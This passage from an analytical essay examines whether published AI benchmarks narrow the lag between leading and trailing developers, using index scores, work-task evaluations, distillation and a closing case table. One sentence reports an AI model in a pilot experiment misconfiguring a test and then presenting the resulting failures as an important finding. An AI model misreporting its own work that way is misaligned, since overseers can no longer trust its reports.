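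This comparison is limited because it covers only five models from four companies and uses a general index, which includes many abilities besides AI research. Progress also sped up during those two years, so followers had to speed up just to keep the same lag. Without public tests, they might have fallen further behind. Nobody can rule this out from the lags alone, but anyone who thinks the tests narrowed the gap has to explain why it narrowed so little.

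A follower's lag is shortest when it releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Other measures give longer lags. According to Mozilla, Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That lag is longer than on the general indexes, even though a program can easily check whether a model has broken into a test computer. This counts somewhat against the idea that followers catch up fastest where a program can check the answers, but the lag may also be longer because some developers chose not to train their models to hack.

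All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic's best unreleased model was about two months of progress ahead of its best public one, according to the company's index scores from November 2026. A developer two months behind Anthropic's public models might therefore be about four months behind the models Anthropic's researchers could use.

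### The leaders look level until they do real work

The leading proprietary developers are closer together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later at the same price. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found no overall winner in independent tests.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Epoch's average gap between open and closed models is eight points, or about four months, so two points correspond to roughly one month. Even that estimate is too precise, because Epoch's score for Fable 5.1 has itself varied by two points. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave it as 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 166, just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

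Epoch has also tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a 17-point difference between the two companies' newer models, although they were roughly level on the index. None of the six models tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees.

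The Remote Labor Index shows wide gaps too. It measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as the professional who originally did it. When the test launched, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

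| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, autumn 2026 | 164 (Fable 5.1) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch's index for software engineering | 167 (Fable 5.1) | 164 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch's own work, October | 65% (Fable 5.1) | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch's own work, November | 82% (Fable 5.2) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index, earlier models | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 6.3% (GPT-5.5) |
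| Remote Labor Index, November | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | About 21% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Both companies do well on public tests, but one is well ahead on work that is harder to score and to train for. This is roughly what one would expect if public tests made developers look more alike than they are. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgement. An AI researcher has to notice mistakes like the one GPT-6 Astra made in one pilot experiment, when it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, then reported the resulting failures as an important finding about their abilities.

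The October tie weakens this explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's own work as well as on its index, and moved apart only after each released another model. Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks, so a big improvement on two or three of them could produce most of a 17-point gap. The Remote Labor Index compares models of different ages and sizes. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, though both are Anthropic models, so differences of this size can reflect the choice of model as much as the company.

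Another explanation is that models look closer together on old tests and further apart on new ones. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Any competitor that improves enough will soon look level with it on both. Designers of new tests look for tasks that separate the best current models. Singularity-Bench, for example, put Claude Opus 5.5 far ahead of the other agents. As a test ages, the gap between models' scores on it will usually narrow even if no developer is catching up.

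The order also depends on the test, so a developer's choice of test can determine whether it appears to lead. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of commercially valuable work, including AI self-improvement, on which the best model at first scored only 12%. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but described it as bad at software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index that Raschka used.

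### One general ability behind many scores

A follower that does well on a public test may simply have built a better model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Scores on popular benchmarks also correlate closely with model scale. A developer that trains a larger and better model should therefore score higher on MLE-bench, even without having looked at it.

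A better way to look for the effect of publishing a test is to compare each model's score with the score expected from its general ability. If publication helps followers, their scores on the test should rise above the expected level after its release, and by more than the leaders' scores do. The followers' scores on similar private tasks should also rise if their models have gained a useful ability and not just practised the test.

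RSI-Dojo comes closest to showing the first of these, because its training raised a small Qwen model's score on PostTrainBench above GPT-5.5's. Few people would expect that model to beat GPT-5.5 at most other tasks, so nearly all of the gain must be specific to the test or very similar work.

The general factor may partly depend on public tests, though, because benchmarks and models shape each other, as Lewis also argues. If every company trains for the same broad range of tests, their models may develop the same strengths and weaknesses. Some of what looks like general ability could then be the combined effect of many public targets, and comparing scores on one test at a time would miss it.

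Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which suggests that these abilities have had the most attention. On the measures where progress sped up, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Most tests of AI research also have answers that a program can check, so developers might reach similar scores on them by training on their own checkable tasks, even without a public benchmark.

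To separate the effect of publishing a test from the effect of easy checking, researchers would need to compare two similar abilities that a program can check equally well, only one of which has a public test. The existing data do not include a clean pair. Still, cybersecurity is a reason not to assume that trailing developers always catch up on checkable tasks.

### What else could bring developers together

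Computing power explains only some of the pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with computing power from Stargate, its huge data-centre project, and a company without such resources would struggle to match the model, whatever tests it had read. But in December 2026 Amazon's best open-weight model was almost three months further behind than Moonshot's, even though Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and Moonshot is a much smaller company in a country that faces US restrictions on advanced chips. Both companies could use the same public tests, so the tests cannot explain the difference either.

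Staff who change jobs take ideas with them, including unpublished ones. If this matters a lot, developers should become more alike even in things that no public test measures. There is a hint of this in pretraining loss. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Anthropic's fell by 0.029 in the 16 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, and by another 0.025 in the following five months. Both companies seem to have sped up in the same year on a measure that neither had been publishing.

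Public benchmarks probably didn't cause the speedup at both companies, since they score finished models and developers can raise their scores without improving pretraining. New chips, shared ideas or help from AI could each have sped up both companies. The Anthropic figures include only one model from before 2026, so the timing is uncertain. Still, the two rivals moved together without a shared public target.

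A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. It has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect the outputs and train on them, which would leave it a few months behind. Raschka's lags of two to six months fit this well, and so does the lack of a clear downward trend since 2024. Both would also fit other explanations, so they do not show that any particular developer copied.

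The best evidence that published tests narrow the gap also partly reflects copying from stronger models. In RSI-Dojo, the benchmark provided the goal and the format, but stronger models provided the solutions. In Meta's SandMLE experiment, the largest Qwen model won only one more medal after reinforcement learning than after imitating Claude. Both experiments suggest that a trailing developer gains most from a public test when it also has access to a leading developer's model.

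Customer demand probably influences what developers build more than any benchmark of AI research does. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that coding and other work by agents helped raise Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the same work at a far lower price. Anthropic's revenue gives rivals enough reason to build coding agents, even without METR's chart.

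Two companies with plenty of money, chips and information can still have different strengths, even in areas where demand is high. Programmers are among the most valuable customers for AI, and public coding benchmarks have existed for years, but GPT-6 Astra still trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, with a score of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index.

Developers also set their own goals. OpenAI, for example, has announced target dates for an automated research intern and then a full automated researcher. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra to be the intern he wanted. OpenAI defines these goals by the work a person could hand over, so a score on MLE-bench would not be enough to meet them. Competitors can also read the dates, so they may focus on an announced goal as they would on a published test, perhaps more strongly.

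Public scores have a more visible role in marketing. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with results such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor. This shows that OpenAI wants customers to notice its scores, but not that the test determined what its researchers worked on, since a company can pick the most flattering results after training a model.

These explanations leave a fairly small role for published tests among the leading companies, which had reason to automate programming because of demand and research because of their own plans. Tests could matter more to developers further back, which have fewer specialists to write tasks and less private data. Even so, a leader's publicly available model may help them more than competitors' benchmarks, because they can use it both to write tasks and to solve them.

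### The seven cases compared

The seven cases differ in what they made public. OpenAI released whole sets of tasks, METR mostly released scores, and Anthropic let METR publish scores but withheld the methods behind them. The more a follower can download and train on, the more it should gain. The results fit this expectation, but only the work on training tasks directly compares models before and after.

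Published tests might have some effects even if no developer catches up. For example, a misleading tie on a saturated test could make the leading developer less cautious even if its real lead had not changed.

In the table, strength of evidence refers to evidence that the case changed the gap between developers, not to how well the test measures AI.

| Case | How it could change the gap | Who probably gains most | Strength of evidence |
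|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 decision to fund and publish agent tests | Draws attention to agents and pays for new tasks | Developers that are behind on agents, including open-source projects | Weak: arguments, a survey and Christiano's guesses about acceleration |
| MLE-bench and PaperBench | Provide tasks and encourage teams to share methods | Followers that can afford to run and improve agents, though OpenAI keeps some papers private | Moderate that methods spread, weak that the gap narrowed |
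| RE-Bench and safety thresholds | Show what leaders expect AI to do, and may create misleading ties | Unclear, since followers get a goal and leaders have better private tests | Weak: no developer is known to have changed its research because of a score |
| METR's time horizons | Show rough positions and attract investment | Distant followers may gain a goal, but the top company may gain more money | Weak: wide influence on debate, little data on funding or research plans |
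| Tests turned into training tasks | Let followers train directly on work like the test | Developers with small open models, especially if they can also imitate a leader's model | Strong for narrow skills, weak for AI research as a whole |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Shows rivals that much faster progress is possible | Followers gain a little, while Anthropic keeps its methods | Indirect: Anthropic's redactions suggest that methods matter more than scores |
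| Perplexity as a shared limit | Reveals positions and would stop the leader first | Followers, if developers agree on a limit and keep to it | Hypothetical: no agreed limit exists |
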